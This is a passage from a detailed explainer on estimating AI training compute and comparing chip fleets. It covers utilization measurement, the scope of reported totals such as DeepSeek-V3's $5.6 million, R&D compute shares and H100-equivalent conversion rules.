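| Likely | Within a factor of 10 | Another important detail is unclear |
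| Speculative | Within a factor of 31 | Hardware or training time comes from plausible ranges or second-hand reports |

MedBERT, a medical language model, is in the middle band instead of the top one because its developers left out two details. They wrote that they had trained it for a week on one V100, an older Nvidia GPU, but they didn't give the number format or say whether they had used the chip's matrix units. Epoch AI reckons that these details could change the estimate by a factor of four. GPT-4 is in the bottom band because its estimate depends on second-hand reports about OpenAI's hardware and schedule.

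A Speculative estimate of 1e25 FLOP covers anything from about 3e23 to 3e26, a nearly thousandfold range. Even a Confident estimate of 5e25 is too imprecise to show whether a model is above the 1e26 threshold used by California and New York.

The labels can overstate the uncertainty in compute, because each one covers compute, parameters and dataset size together, and Epoch AI sets it by the least certain of the three. If a developer reported its FLOP exactly but kept its dataset secret, and Epoch AI entered a rough guess for the dataset's size, the whole record would get a wide band.

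When a developer discloses only some details of a training run, GPU-hours can be estimated more closely than FLOP. *Puro-2B* (2026), a report on a small model trained on consumer GPUs, compares its costs with those of MobileLLM-R1, whose developers gave the number of GPUs but not the type. They used 128 GPUs for two phases of four to five days each and two more of one to two days each. The total is between 30,720 and 43,008 GPU-hours, a difference of only 40%. *Puro-2B* assumes the GPUs were A100s because an earlier MobileLLM paper named them. If they were H100s, the same hours could represent three times as many FLOP.

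### Do the two methods agree?

In its 2022 guide to the methods, Epoch AI tried both on a few models with enough public information, and the results differed by at most a factor of 1.7. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) used this comparison to estimate the uncertainty in its growth rates. It multiplied each model's compute by a random number between one half and two, refitted the trend, and repeated this many times.

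A factor of two seems reasonable for well-documented models, but it comes from the handful of cases with the best information. We can't infer much from it about models for which Epoch AI had to guess the type of chip.

For a larger comparison, Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2025), in *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising*, needed GPU-hours to estimate energy use and carbon emissions. Only 131 of the 897 models in their copy of Epoch AI's database had both a training time and a number of chips. For others, they could divide the training FLOP by the chip's peak speed, which gives the GPU-hours the run would have taken at that speed.

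For 119 models, they could calculate the hours both ways. They treated the hours from training time and chip numbers as correct and divided the full-speed hours by them. The result is an implied utilization, so it should be below 100%. They classed anything above 100% or below 10% as an anomaly and found 19 anomalies, or 16% of the models.

Many of the anomalies came from fine-tuned models, which developers make by training an existing model a little further. For these models, the FLOP total included the original model's training, while the hours covered only the fine-tuning. Other anomalies arose because Epoch AI used a different peak for the chip than the researchers' own hardware data did. Morand and colleagues consider both kinds harmless for their purposes, since they used the reported hours for these models anyway. These mismatches are a bigger problem for anyone who assumes the database's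 FLOP totals match the hours beside them.

Without the anomalies, the average utilization was about 27%, the same value that *How Green Can AI Be?* (Morand, Ligozat and Névéol, 2024) had found with 87 models. In the later study, a straight-line fit on logarithmic scales explained 98% of the variation in GPU-hours. Because the models range from tiny to enormous, a fit on these scales can be this good even if many individual estimates are wrong by a factor of two. The 10% cut-off may also have removed some correct figures, since one real stage of Beam's training ran at 7.7%.

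More seriously, the two sets of hours were not fully independent. Epoch AI derived some of its FLOP totals from hardware and training time, using an assumed utilization. For those models, dividing the FLOP by the peak and comparing the result with the hours just gives back the utilization Epoch AI assumed. Some of the supposedly reported hours were also estimates. For example, Morand and colleagues use 57 million A100-hours for GPT-4, although OpenAI never disclosed its hardware or training time. The 27% is useful as a rough average, but the study can't show how accurate the FLOP totals are.

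### When the reported utilization is wrong

When a developer reports its utilization, that figure usually comes from an operation count too, so it removes less guesswork from the hardware method than it seems to. The training software calculates how many operations each step should take, based on the model's design, and divides by the time the step took.

This makes close agreement between the methods less impressive than it looks. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports 790 accelerator-hours on Nvidia GH200s, at 382 trillion FLOP/s each, for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens. Multiplying the time by the speed gives 1.09e21 FLOP, and the short formula gives 1.02e21. For a 3-billion-parameter model in the same paper, the two results are within 5% of each other. But if the software calculated the speed in the usual way, both methods depend on much the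 same count of operations.

Pedersen and colleagues at Nvidia looked for a measurement that didn't depend on one. A review of some of Nvidia's clusters had found an average utilization of about 20% over two weeks, when 35% to 50% would have been healthy. Only about a fifth of the workloads reported their utilization, so the reviewers couldn't tell where the waste was.

The researchers turned to counters built into the chips. One of these records the fraction of clock ticks during which the tensor cores are working. Another gives the current clock speed. Multiplying them gives an estimate of utilization:

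utilization ≈ fraction of ticks with tensor cores active × (actual clock speed ÷ maximum clock speed)

If the tensor cores are active for 40% of clock cycles and the clock runs at three quarters of its maximum speed, utilization is 30%. This calculation doesn't require knowing the model's design or the number format. In tests on 3,500 matrix multiplications of known size, the raw result was usually one to two percentage points too high, mostly because chips pad awkwardly sized matrices with zeros and multiply those too. After correcting for the padding, nearly all the estimates were within two percentage points of the true value.

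The team then compared the counters with the utilization that the software had reported for 608 real training jobs, which Nvidia's researchers had run on 8 to 5,888 H100s each in August and September 2025. The averages were almost identical, at 25.1% from the software and 25.0% from the counters, but the agreement was much worse for individual jobs. The correlation was only 0.53, where 1 would mean that the two measures rose and fell exactly together.

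One job on 288 GPUs looked like one of the most efficient in the fleet, with a reported utilization of 54.27%, but the counters showed 25.58%. The model was a mixture of experts that shrank its data from 2,048 numbers per token to 512 before sending it to the experts, so that they had less to multiply. Megatron-LM, Nvidia's training software, counted the experts' work as if they received all 2,048, which made the operation count about three times too high. With the correct formula, the job's utilization fell to 18.45%.

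If a developer had published that job's GPU-hours with the original 54.27%, an outsider who applied the hardware method correctly would still have calculated three times the actual FLOP.

A similar mistake affected a group of models that combined several kinds of layer, because the software counted every layer as an ordinary attention layer followed by an ordinary dense one. It reported 24.51% for one job, while the counters showed 15.56%. After the team corrected the formula, the two figures agreed to within about one percentage point in later runs of a similar design.

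When Pedersen and colleagues removed the 82 jobs affected by these two errors, the correlation rose from 0.53 to 0.78. They conclude that large disagreements consistently came from wrong operation counts, not from the counters. This fits the cases they investigated, but about one in six of the remaining jobs still differed by more than ten percentage points. For the 288-GPU job, the counter reading was still seven points above the corrected figure, which is more than padding usually adds.

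Part of the remaining difference may come from definitions, because the counters register all the work the tensor cores do, including work that MFU deliberately excludes. In another case, a video-generation model had a reported utilization of 26% while the counters showed 34%. The software had not counted the recalculation of discarded results, and including it raised the reported figure to 33%. Pedersen and colleagues treat the omission as an error, but 26% was correct under the usual definition of MFU and was the right figure for estimating the model's training compute. Using the counters' 34% instead would overestimate the useful work by about 30%.

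## Which work does a reported total include?

The final training run is only part of the computing used to develop a model, and reported totals differ in how much of the rest they include. A developer can therefore report its accelerator-hours accurately and still give readers the wrong idea of how much computing the model took.

| Work | What it involves | How one total treats it |
|---|---|---|
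| Final run | The training that produces the released model | The only work in DeepSeek-V3's 2.788 million hours |
| Failed runs | Steps that the developer loses in a crash or throws away | In Beam's 3.2 million hours, but not in its 2.5 million |
| Experiments | Smaller runs that test designs and data | DeepSeek leaves them out |
| Reinforcement learning | The model attempts tasks, and training favors the attempts that score well | The only stage in MiniMax-M1's $0.53 million |
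| Synthetic data | Other models write text for the training | DeepSeek gives no separate figure |
| Base model | The existing model that a developer trains further | Missing from Llama-SEA-LION's 76,000 hours |
| Inference | Running finished models for users | About $1.8 billion of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 |
| Idle chips | Time that the developer pays for and doesn't use | Adds to a rental bill but not to a FLOP total |

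The biggest omission from a reported total can be the computing used to train the base model. Llama-SEA-LION is a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B that a Singaporean team adapted to Southeast Asian languages. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists 12,800 H200-hours and 63,360 H100-hours for the adaptation, or about 76,000 accelerator-hours in all. Meta had reported 7 million H100-hours for the base model, about 90 times as many. A government could use the smaller figure to budget for adapting an existing model, but not for training one from scratch.

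The same guide lists $0.53 million for MiniMax-M1, a Chinese reasoning model, in the same column as DeepSeek-V3's $5.576 million. It labels the M1 figure as the cost of the reinforcement learning stage, which took 512 H800s three weeks, but a reader skimming the column could conclude that M1 cost a tenth as much as V3. Before that stage, MiniMax had trained one of its earlier models on another 7.5 trillion tokens. That training comes to 2.1e24 FLOP by the short formula, given the model's 46 billion active parameters. At DeepSeek-V3's implied utilization of 35%, it would have taken about 1.7 million H800-hours, more than six times as many as the reinforcement learning.

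### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

DeepSeek published the most famous of these totals in December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) breaks it down by stage:

| Stage | H800-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

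DeepSeek wrote that its reported costs "include only the official training of DeepSeek-V3". They exclude salaries, earlier research and ablation experiments, in which researchers change or remove one part of a design to see its effect. The total is based on rental prices, but DeepSeek trained the model on its own cluster, so the total is not what the company paid for the hardware.

DeepSeek did not list every omission, though. In post-training, V3 learned partly from the output of one of DeepSeek's R1-series reasoning models. The table has no line for training that model and doesn't show whether the 5,000 hours include generating the output.

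Few people outside the field noticed the figure until DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025. R1 was built on V3 and performed about as well as OpenAI's best public reasoning model, and within a week DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's U.S. store. Many news reports then compared the $5.6 million with the billions that American companies were spending on AI, sometimes describing it as the cost of R1 or of DeepSeek's whole effort. On January 27 Nvidia's shares fell 17%, which cut its market value by nearly $600 billion, then the largest one-day loss for any company. R1's quality and low prices also gave investors reason to wonder how many chips the industry would need, so the fall cannot be blamed on the misread figure alone.

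A few days later the chip research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer, the hedge fund it grew out of, had access to about 50,000 Nvidia GPUs of the H100's generation and had spent about $1.6 billion on servers. The two companies shared the chips, which High-Flyer also used for trading. The estimate is compatible with DeepSeek's total, because a fleet of that size could supply 438 million accelerator-hours a year, and V3's training took 0.6% of that.

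DeepSeek's reported total of 2.8 million GPU-hours agrees well with the number of operations its model needed, as the previous section showed. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimated a similar total, about 2.5 million, from general formulas for training compute. Other critics therefore had little reason for doubting the hours themselves, though neither check covers the experiments that DeepSeek left out.

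The critics had a better case against DeepSeek's presentation. The report's abstract gives 2.788 million hours for V3's "full training" and doesn't mention the exclusions. Researchers would probably understand "full training" as every stage of the released model, but a journalist or investor could easily take it to mean everything DeepSeek spent developing V3. Still, DeepSeek stated the exclusions plainly in the introduction, right after the dollar figure, and the people who repeated that figure without them deserve most of the blame.

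The V3 total is useful when compared with a total of the same scope. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares it with Meta's total for Llama 3.1 405B, which also covers the training of one released model. Meta used 11 times as many hours, and the operation counts differ by about the same factor. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar comparison in January 2025. He wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and argued that V3 was roughly in line with the usual fall in costs. Amodei runs a competitor and was arguing for tighter chip export controls, but he did compare one training run with another. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models for academics, compares V3's $5.6 million with an estimate of $50 million to $100 million for GPT-4 without explaining what either figure covers.

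Even fact-checkers have got the V3 figures wrong. *DeepResearchEval* (2026), a paper on grading AI-written research reports, includes a statement that V3 took "2,788M" GPU-hours, which is a thousand times the actual number. A human annotator marked the statement as correct. The paper's AI checker flagged the error, but wrongly labelled the $5.6 million figure a community estimate that DeepSeek's paper did not report.

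A similar misunderstanding followed in September 2025, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper. Its supplement gave a cost of $294,000 for 147,000 H800-hours, again at $2 an hour. About 101,000 of those hours went to R1-Zero, an experimental predecessor, 41,000 to R1 itself and 5,000 to creating training data. News outlets reported that R1 had cost $294,000 to train, and some compared this with the more than $100 million that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had mentioned for training large models.

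But R1 started from the V3 base model. Adding V3's pretraining and its extension to longer texts brings the total to 2.93 million hours, or about $5.9 million, 20 times the headline figure. This total still excludes experiments, including some that DeepSeek ran on A100s with smaller models.

### How developers divide their compute

Experiments and other development work can account for most of a company's research and development (R&D) compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024 and about $2 billion on inference compute. Only about $500 million of the R&D compute went to the final training runs of released models.

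The $5 billion R&D total comes from press reports on documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so it relies on projections for the last months of the year. The reports gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, but the $1 billion was only one year's share of a cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years and counted $2 billion. If the cost was spread over three years, the R&D total would be $6 billion.

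The estimate for the final runs is even rougher. GPT-4.5 was probably the most expensive model in it, and Epoch AI estimated its cost from three inputs:

- 40,000 to 100,000 H100s
- 90 to 165 days of training
- $1.50 to $3 per H100-hour

The three low values together give $130 million, and the three high values give $1.2 billion. Even the higher amount is less than a quarter of the $5 billion, so most of OpenAI's R&D compute almost certainly went to something other than final runs.

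Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared it with estimates for the models they had released:

| Developer | Period | R&D compute | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
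| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2%, which is a little too low because the spending total still includes research on them.

If DeepSeek divided its compute like these companies, V3's $5.6 million would imply $25 million to $58 million of R&D compute. This is only an illustration, because the shares describe whole companies and nobody outside DeepSeek knows how it divides its compute.

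These are also shares of spending, and the shares of FLOP probably differ. Denain and Wu point out that experiments tend to use chips less efficiently, because of debugging, failed jobs and waiting between runs. If final runs had twice the utilization of everything else and took 10% of the spending, they would account for 18% of the operations.

There may be no right answer to which work counts towards a single model. In *Can AI companies become profitable?*, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) tried to estimate what OpenAI spent developing GPT-5. They had to decide whether to include failed experiments and the work on o1 and o3, OpenAI's earlier reasoning models. They counted R&D spending in the four months between the releases of o3 and GPT-5, which came to around $5 billion, including salaries. An earlier starting date would have given a larger figure.

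The figures for OpenAI's 2025 spending suggest different shares for inference. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) uses a reported $16.3 billion for cloud computing that year. Sevilla and colleagues put inference at about $8.8 billion, which would be 54% of that total and leave $7.5 billion for R&D. But in the same article they assume that inference takes 40% of compute. TechSpot, reporting on OpenAI's accounts, gives $19.18 billion for all R&D expenses, of which $10.59 billion went to Microsoft. If that payment was all for computing, $5.7 billion of the cloud bill, or 35%, was left for inference.

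Some of the disagreement may come from bookkeeping. For example, Sevilla and colleagues suspect that OpenAI recorded the computing for its free users as a marketing expense in early 2025. Inference therefore accounted for between 35% and 54% of OpenAI's cloud spending, compared with about a quarter in 2024. None of these figures separates the final runs from other research.

Anthropic's split in 2025 was similar, with $4.1 billion for R&D compute and $2.7 billion for inference, according to Epoch AI. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

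### Owned, rented and used

A company's chip total can mean the chips it owns or the chips it uses. OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they use and rent them from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, but Google says about half of its machine-learning computing goes to its cloud business. Some of the rest supports products such as recommendation systems. By Epoch AI's median estimate, Google DeepMind used less than a third of what Google owned. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, and its AI lab used less than half of them.

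Adding one company's owned chips to another's used chips can count the same hardware twice. For instance, Anthropic rents some of Google's chips, so they belong in both Google's owned total and Anthropic's used total. Chips can also get a new user without changing owner, as when Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent all of Colossus 1, an xAI data center with about 300,000 H100-equivalents.

Some chips that have been sold are not yet in use. Epoch AI estimates that chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If installation takes three months, about 16 million of them were running by then, and if it takes six months, about 12 million were.

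Two companies can look further apart in spending than in capacity. Anthropic's cloud bill for 2025 was about 42% of OpenAI's, but an OpenAI memo put Anthropic's year-end data center power at roughly three quarters of OpenAI's. To explain the difference, Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, that its Amazon and Google chips may have been cheaper, and that the two companies may have counted different things.

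Anthropic and OpenAI differ in how they count the computing that cloud companies use to serve their models. A business can get Claude through Amazon, or an OpenAI model through Microsoft, without dealing with the developer. Anthropic pays for this computing and records all the revenue. Before 2026, OpenAI didn't pay for it and recorded only 20% of the revenue. Since a new agreement in April 2026, OpenAI has received no share of what Microsoft earns this way.

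Whether this computing belongs in the developer's total depends on what the total is for. It belongs in an estimate of how much computing goes into running OpenAI's models. But OpenAI can't move Microsoft's chips from serving customers to research, so including them would exaggerate how much computing OpenAI could use to train its next model.

Epoch AI estimates that including the computing that serves customers through cloud companies changes a developer's total by around 10% to 25%. In May 2026 it had allowed for a change of as much as 50% for OpenAI. Its current estimates follow each company's bookkeeping, so Anthropic's 1.19 million H100-equivalents include this computing and OpenAI's 1.74 million probably don't. On those figures, OpenAI was 46% ahead at the end of 2025. Excluding this computing from Anthropic's total, where it makes up roughly 10%, would raise OpenAI's lead to 62%. Adding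 it to OpenAI's total instead, at Epoch AI's high estimate of 25%, would raise the lead to 83%.

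## How are different chips added into one total?

OpenAI rents mostly Nvidia GPUs, while Anthropic uses a mixture of Nvidia GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon Trainiums. Anyone comparing the two companies has to decide how many Trainiums are worth one GPU. The usual answer is the H100-equivalent (H100e), which rates each chip by its peak speed on paper. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) uses dense 8-bit peaks:

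H100e = number of chips × dense 8-bit peak of each ÷ dense 8-bit peak of an H100

The H100's 8-bit peak is 1,979 trillion operations per second. The 8-bit numbers can be floating point (FP8) or integers (INT8), so older chips like the A100, which support only INT8, can still be counted by their 8-bit peak. If a chip has no 8-bit mode, Epoch AI uses its 16-bit peak. In 2024 it used 16-bit peaks for every chip, so it divided each chip's peak by the H100's 16-bit figure, 989 trillion.

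For most chips the change makes almost no difference. Suppose a company has 100,000 each of five common chips (peaks in trillions of operations per second):

| Chip | 16-bit peak | 8-bit peak | H100e per chip, 16-bit | H100e per chip, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 624 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| H100 | 989 | 1,979 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GB200 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 2.53 | 2.53 |
| Trainium2 | 667 | 1,299 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
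| TPUv7 | 2,307 | 4,614 | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| Whole fleet | | | 685,000 | 683,000 |

The company's 500,000 chips are equivalent to about 684,000 H100s. The two versions of the H100-equivalent total agree to within 0.3% because halving the number of bits doubles the speed of nearly all these chips, including the H100 they are compared with.

### Rubin counts double

Rubin, the GPU that Nvidia began selling in 2026, doesn't follow this pattern. Nvidia lists a dense peak of 4,000 trillion operations per second in BF16 and 17,500 trillion in FP8, which is 4.4 times as many. One Rubin counts as 4.0 H100s under the 2024 rule and 8.8 under the current one. If the company above bought 100,000 Rubins, its total would rise to 1.09 million H100-equivalents under the 2024 rule and 1.57 million under the current one.

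The current 8-bit rule lowers the value of some older chips. Google's TPU v4 has the same peak in 8-bit and 16-bit formats, 275 trillion operations per second, so the rule cuts its value from 0.28 of an H100 to 0.14. The data behind Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* count 66,457 TPU v4s from late 2022 as 9,234 H100-equivalents. The 16-bit rule would have given about 18,500. Because the 8-bit rule also raises the value of the newest chips, it makes growth look faster.

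Even "8-bit" can be ambiguous, because it covers both INT8 and FP8 numbers. A specification table published by Wccftech lists Rubin's INT8 speed as 250 trillion operations per second, a seventieth of its FP8 speed. A reader who used the INT8 figure would count a Rubin as an eighth of an H100. Epoch AI accepts either format, so it presumably means the faster one.

Whether the 8-bit or 16-bit rule better reflects Rubin's output depends on what its owner runs. A developer that still trains entirely in BF16 gets the work of four H100s from each Rubin. One that does most of its multiplications in FP8, as DeepSeek did for V3, could get close to nine if utilization held up. Nvidia projects that Rubin can train a very large mixture-of-experts model in a month with a quarter as many GPUs as the GB200 would need. That is much closer to the 8-bit rule, which counts one Rubin as 3.5 GB200s, than to the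 16-bit rule, which counts it as 1.6. But Nvidia sells the chip, and its projection may assume that much of the training would use 4-bit numbers.

### The formula in US export law

The US government has a different way to compare chips across formats. Its export controls use total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = dense peak in trillions of operations per second × bits per number

Exporters calculate TPP for every format the chip supports and report the highest result. An H100 gets about 15,800 at either 16 bits (989 × 16) or 8 bits (1,979 × 8). The main threshold is 4,800, just below the A100's 4,992. A second threshold of 1,600 applies to chips with high performance for their silicon area. The H100 and its successor, the H200, have about 3.3 times the TPP of the main threshold. The Washington think tank IFP writes that they exceed the TPP thresholds by almost ten times, which is right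 only for the lower one.

Dividing a chip's TPP by the H100's gives a third kind of H100-equivalent, which can differ from both of the others:

| Chip | H100e, 16-bit | H100e, 8-bit | TPP relative to H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v4 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| GB200 | 2.53 | 2.53 | 2.53 |
| GB300 | 2.53 | 2.53 | 3.79 |
| Rubin | 4.04 | 8.84 | 8.84 |

The GB300, Nvidia's 2025 upgrade of the GB200, has a dense 4-bit peak of 15,000 trillion operations per second, up from 10,000, but is no faster in 8-bit or 16-bit arithmetic. TPP counts the full 4-bit increase.

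Epoch AI uses the 8-bit rule to count chip fleets and TPP to estimate how much performance buyers get per dollar. The choice of measure has a large effect on recent totals because the GB300 was Nvidia's best-selling AI chip by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's figures for spending and performance per dollar imply that Nvidia sold about 3.9 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of that year, measured by TPP. By the 8-bit rule, it sold 2.96 million. Both figures are valid, but it would be misleading to add them together or to compare one company's TPP figure with another's 8-bit figure.

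### What peak speed leaves out

Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market to pass the export rules of the time. Its TPP is 2,368, just under a limit of 2,400 that applied to less dense chips, and it counts as 0.15 of an H100. But the rules didn't limit how fast a chip could read its memory. The H20 reads 4 trillion bytes a second, compared with 3.35 trillion for the H100.

Memory speed matters most when a model generates text. To produce each token, the chip has to read all the model's active parameters. If the model has 8 billion parameters and stores them in 8 bits each, that means reading 8 billion bytes:

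- For a single user, an H100 can generate at most about 420 tokens per second, and an H20 can generate 500.
- With many users, the chip reads the parameters once and applies them to everyone's text, so arithmetic becomes the limit. An H100 can then generate up to about 124,000 tokens per second in total, and an H20 18,500.

The H20 is faster up to about 44 simultaneous users, and the H100 is faster above that. In practice the chip must also read stored data about each user's earlier text, which helps the H20. So an H20 might be worth anywhere from 0.15 to 1.2 H100s, depending on the job.

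The US government eventually took this into account. In April 2025, it restricted the H20 based on the speed of the chip's memory and its connections to other chips. Its January 2026 rule on selling H200s to China limits memory bandwidth as well as TPP.

The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100, so it counts as exactly one H100-equivalent, even though it has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the extra memory could add about $4,000 to the price. Epoch AI combines sales of the two chips because Nvidia doesn't report them separately.

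Prices suggest that customers care about much more than peak speed. Epoch AI's sales data has these typical prices:

| Chip | H100e | Price | Price per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 0.15 | $12,000 | $80,000 |
| H100 | 1.00 | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| AMD MI300X | 1.32 | $12,500 | $9,500 |

Chinese buyers paid about half the price of an H100 for the H20, which had 15% of its peak speed. They had few legal alternatives, so the price partly reflects scarcity, but many probably wanted the H20 for running models. AMD's MI300X cost about the same as the H20 and had nearly nine times the peak speed. It also had much more memory than an H100, so a lack of memory can't explain its low price. More likely, AMD had to offer a discount to win over developers, who had written most of their software for Nvidia's chips.

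Software can greatly change a chip's output without changing how many H100-equivalents it counts as. *The State of Scaling LLM Inference (NV vs. AMD)* (2026) discusses a benchmark of chips running language models. One test on GB300s used multi-token prediction, in which the model proposes several tokens and checks them together. At 150 tokens per second for each user, this cut the cost of a million tokens on the same hardware by a factor of about 21, from about $2.35 to $0.11, with no measurable loss of accuracy.

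In the same benchmark, Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300, performed up to 100 times better than H100s. By the 8-bit rule, a GB200 counts as only 2.5 H100s. The 100-fold figure is a best case with Blackwell using 4-bit numbers, so it would be a poor basis for a general conversion. Still, much of the gap is real and comes from the network. Nvidia links 72 Blackwell GPUs closely enough to share one large model, whereas a standard H100 server links eight. Nvidia describes the data center, rather than a single server, as "the unit of compute" for its newer Rubin systems.

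Epoch AI has started to measure some of this separately. In November, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced the Inference Performance Index, which includes memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. Nine days later, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) applied the index to chip sales. It found that capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6 times. Someone who used H100-equivalents to estimate how many agents the world's chips could run would therefore have underestimated the growth.

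The formula also leaves out utilization. An H100 running at 40% of its peak does more computation than a GB200 running at 15%, even though the formula counts the GB200 as 2.5 H100s.

### Better than counting chips

Counting chips is much worse than using H100-equivalents because it treats all chips as the same. Epoch AI's sales data includes the TPU v4i, a small Google chip that counts as 0.07 of an H100. A Rubin counts as 126 times as much as a TPU v4i. No plausible correction for memory or software would make those two chips equal.

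Google's recent purchases are a less extreme example of what a chip count leaves out. Broadcom, which helps Google design its TPUs and arranges their production, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026. That was 65% more than in the quarter before, but Josh You (2026) estimates in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that their total computing power doubled. The average chip went from about 2.1 H100-equivalents to 2.5 because Google was moving to more powerful TPUs.

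An estimate in H100-equivalents requires more information than a chip count, because the analyst has to know which chips a company bought. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, the group decided in January 2026 that Google had switched to new TPU generations faster than the group had assumed. The revision raised its estimate of the number of TPUs by 5% and of their total computing power by 36%.

Even with an accurate conversion, the total will be wrong if the chips are miscounted. In March 2026 Epoch AI stopped inferring the number of Trainium2s from Anthropic's data centers and used Amazon's own disclosures instead, which lowered its estimate from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million. That removed more than 700,000 H100-equivalents, or about 5% of the 15 million that Epoch AI had announced for the world in January. Whether a Trainium2 counts as 0.66 or 0.67 of an H100 makes very little difference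 by comparison.

H100-equivalents work best for large fleets of recent chips doing similar work, where the errors are modest and partly cancel out. If two companies have similar chips and one has twice as many H100-equivalents, ranking it higher is probably correct. The unit is much less reliable for comparing a fleet of H20s that serves a chatbot with a fleet of Rubins that trains a model.

### One GPU or two?

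Before converting chips, an analyst has to know what the seller counts as one chip. Each Blackwell GPU contains two dies, which are separate pieces of silicon, joined in one package. Buyers normally count the package as one GPU, as Nvidia does in its specifications. But in October 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said the company had shipped 6 million Blackwell GPUs. Epoch AI concluded that he was counting dies and that the company had shipped 3 million packages.

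This mistake is easy to make, and it doubles the total. Six million GPUs at 2.53 H100-equivalents each would be 15.2 million, slightly more than Epoch AI's January estimate for all the AI chips in the world. The correct total is 7.6 million, from 3 million packages. Epoch AI's own model, which is based on Nvidia's revenue, had put sales at 2.54 million packages, about 15% below Huang's figure of 3 million but close enough to clearly rule out 6 million.

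Nvidia has changed what it counts as a GPU twice. It named its Blackwell racks NVL72, after their 72 packages. In March 2025 Huang said that this had been a mistake and that Nvidia would count dies from the Rubin generation on, so the next rack became the NVL144. TechSpot reported the NVL144's speed as 3.6 exaflops (3.6e18 operations per second) in FP4 and 1.2 in FP8. By January 2026 Nvidia had gone back to counting packages, and it now sells essentially the same rack, with nearly the same ratings, as the Vera Rubin NVL72.

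Multiplying the 144 GPUs in the old name by 8.8 gives about 1,270 H100-equivalents, but the rack's actual total is about 640. The safest check is to start with the speed of the whole rack, which doesn't depend on how Nvidia counts GPUs. At 1,260,000 trillion FP8 operations per second, the rack equals 637 H100s.

Other companies also put two dies in a package. AMD's MI250X appears to software as two GPUs, although AMD sells it as one. Huawei's Ascend 910C joins two dies similar to the one in its older 910B. Epoch AI counts the 910C as 0.77 of an H100 and the 910B as 0.35. A Chinese company reported to have 100,000 Huawei chips could therefore have about 35,000 or 77,000 H100-equivalents, depending on whether the chips are 910Bs or 910Cs.

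Small differences between versions of a chip matter less. Nvidia rates a Blackwell GPU in a GB200 system about 10% higher than a standalone B200. Epoch AI uses the higher rating for both because most buyers choose the GB200 systems.

### Exaflops for sale

Chip companies tend to advertise a chip's speed in its fastest number format, with sparsity if possible. Nvidia's specification for a site with 40,000 Rubin GPUs shows how much choice they have. The last row is the number of GPUs multiplied by Nvidia's 64-bit rating for one GPU.

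| Number format | Peak, in exaflops |
|---|---|
| 4-bit, with sparsity | 2,000 |
| 4-bit, dense | 1,400 |
| 8-bit, dense | 700 |
| 16-bit, dense | 160 |
| 64-bit | 1.3 |

Halving the sparse figure, the usual way to estimate dense performance, would give 1,000 exaflops for 4-bit arithmetic here instead of the 1,400 that Nvidia lists.

When Nvidia launched its Rubin systems in January 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that a Rubin GPU offered five times the 4-bit inference performance of the GB200 and 3.5 times its training performance. The fivefold figure compares Rubin's sparse peak of 50,000 trillion operations per second with the GB200's dense peak of 10,000 trillion. When dense peaks are used for both chips, Rubin's is 3.5 times the GB200's in 4-bit and 8-bit arithmetic, but only 1.6 times in 16-bit.

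Comparisons over many years mix number formats even more. TechSpot wrote that a Vera Rubin board with two GPUs had roughly 100 times the raw computing power of Nvidia's "Volta-based" DGX-1 server. It gave the board's speed as 100,000 trillion operations per second in FP4 and the server's as 170 trillion in FP16, a ratio of nearly 600. The 170 trillion figure is for an earlier version of the server. The Volta version reached almost 1,000 trillion, which explains the factor of 100. If both machines use 16-bit numbers, the Rubin board is about eight times as fast.

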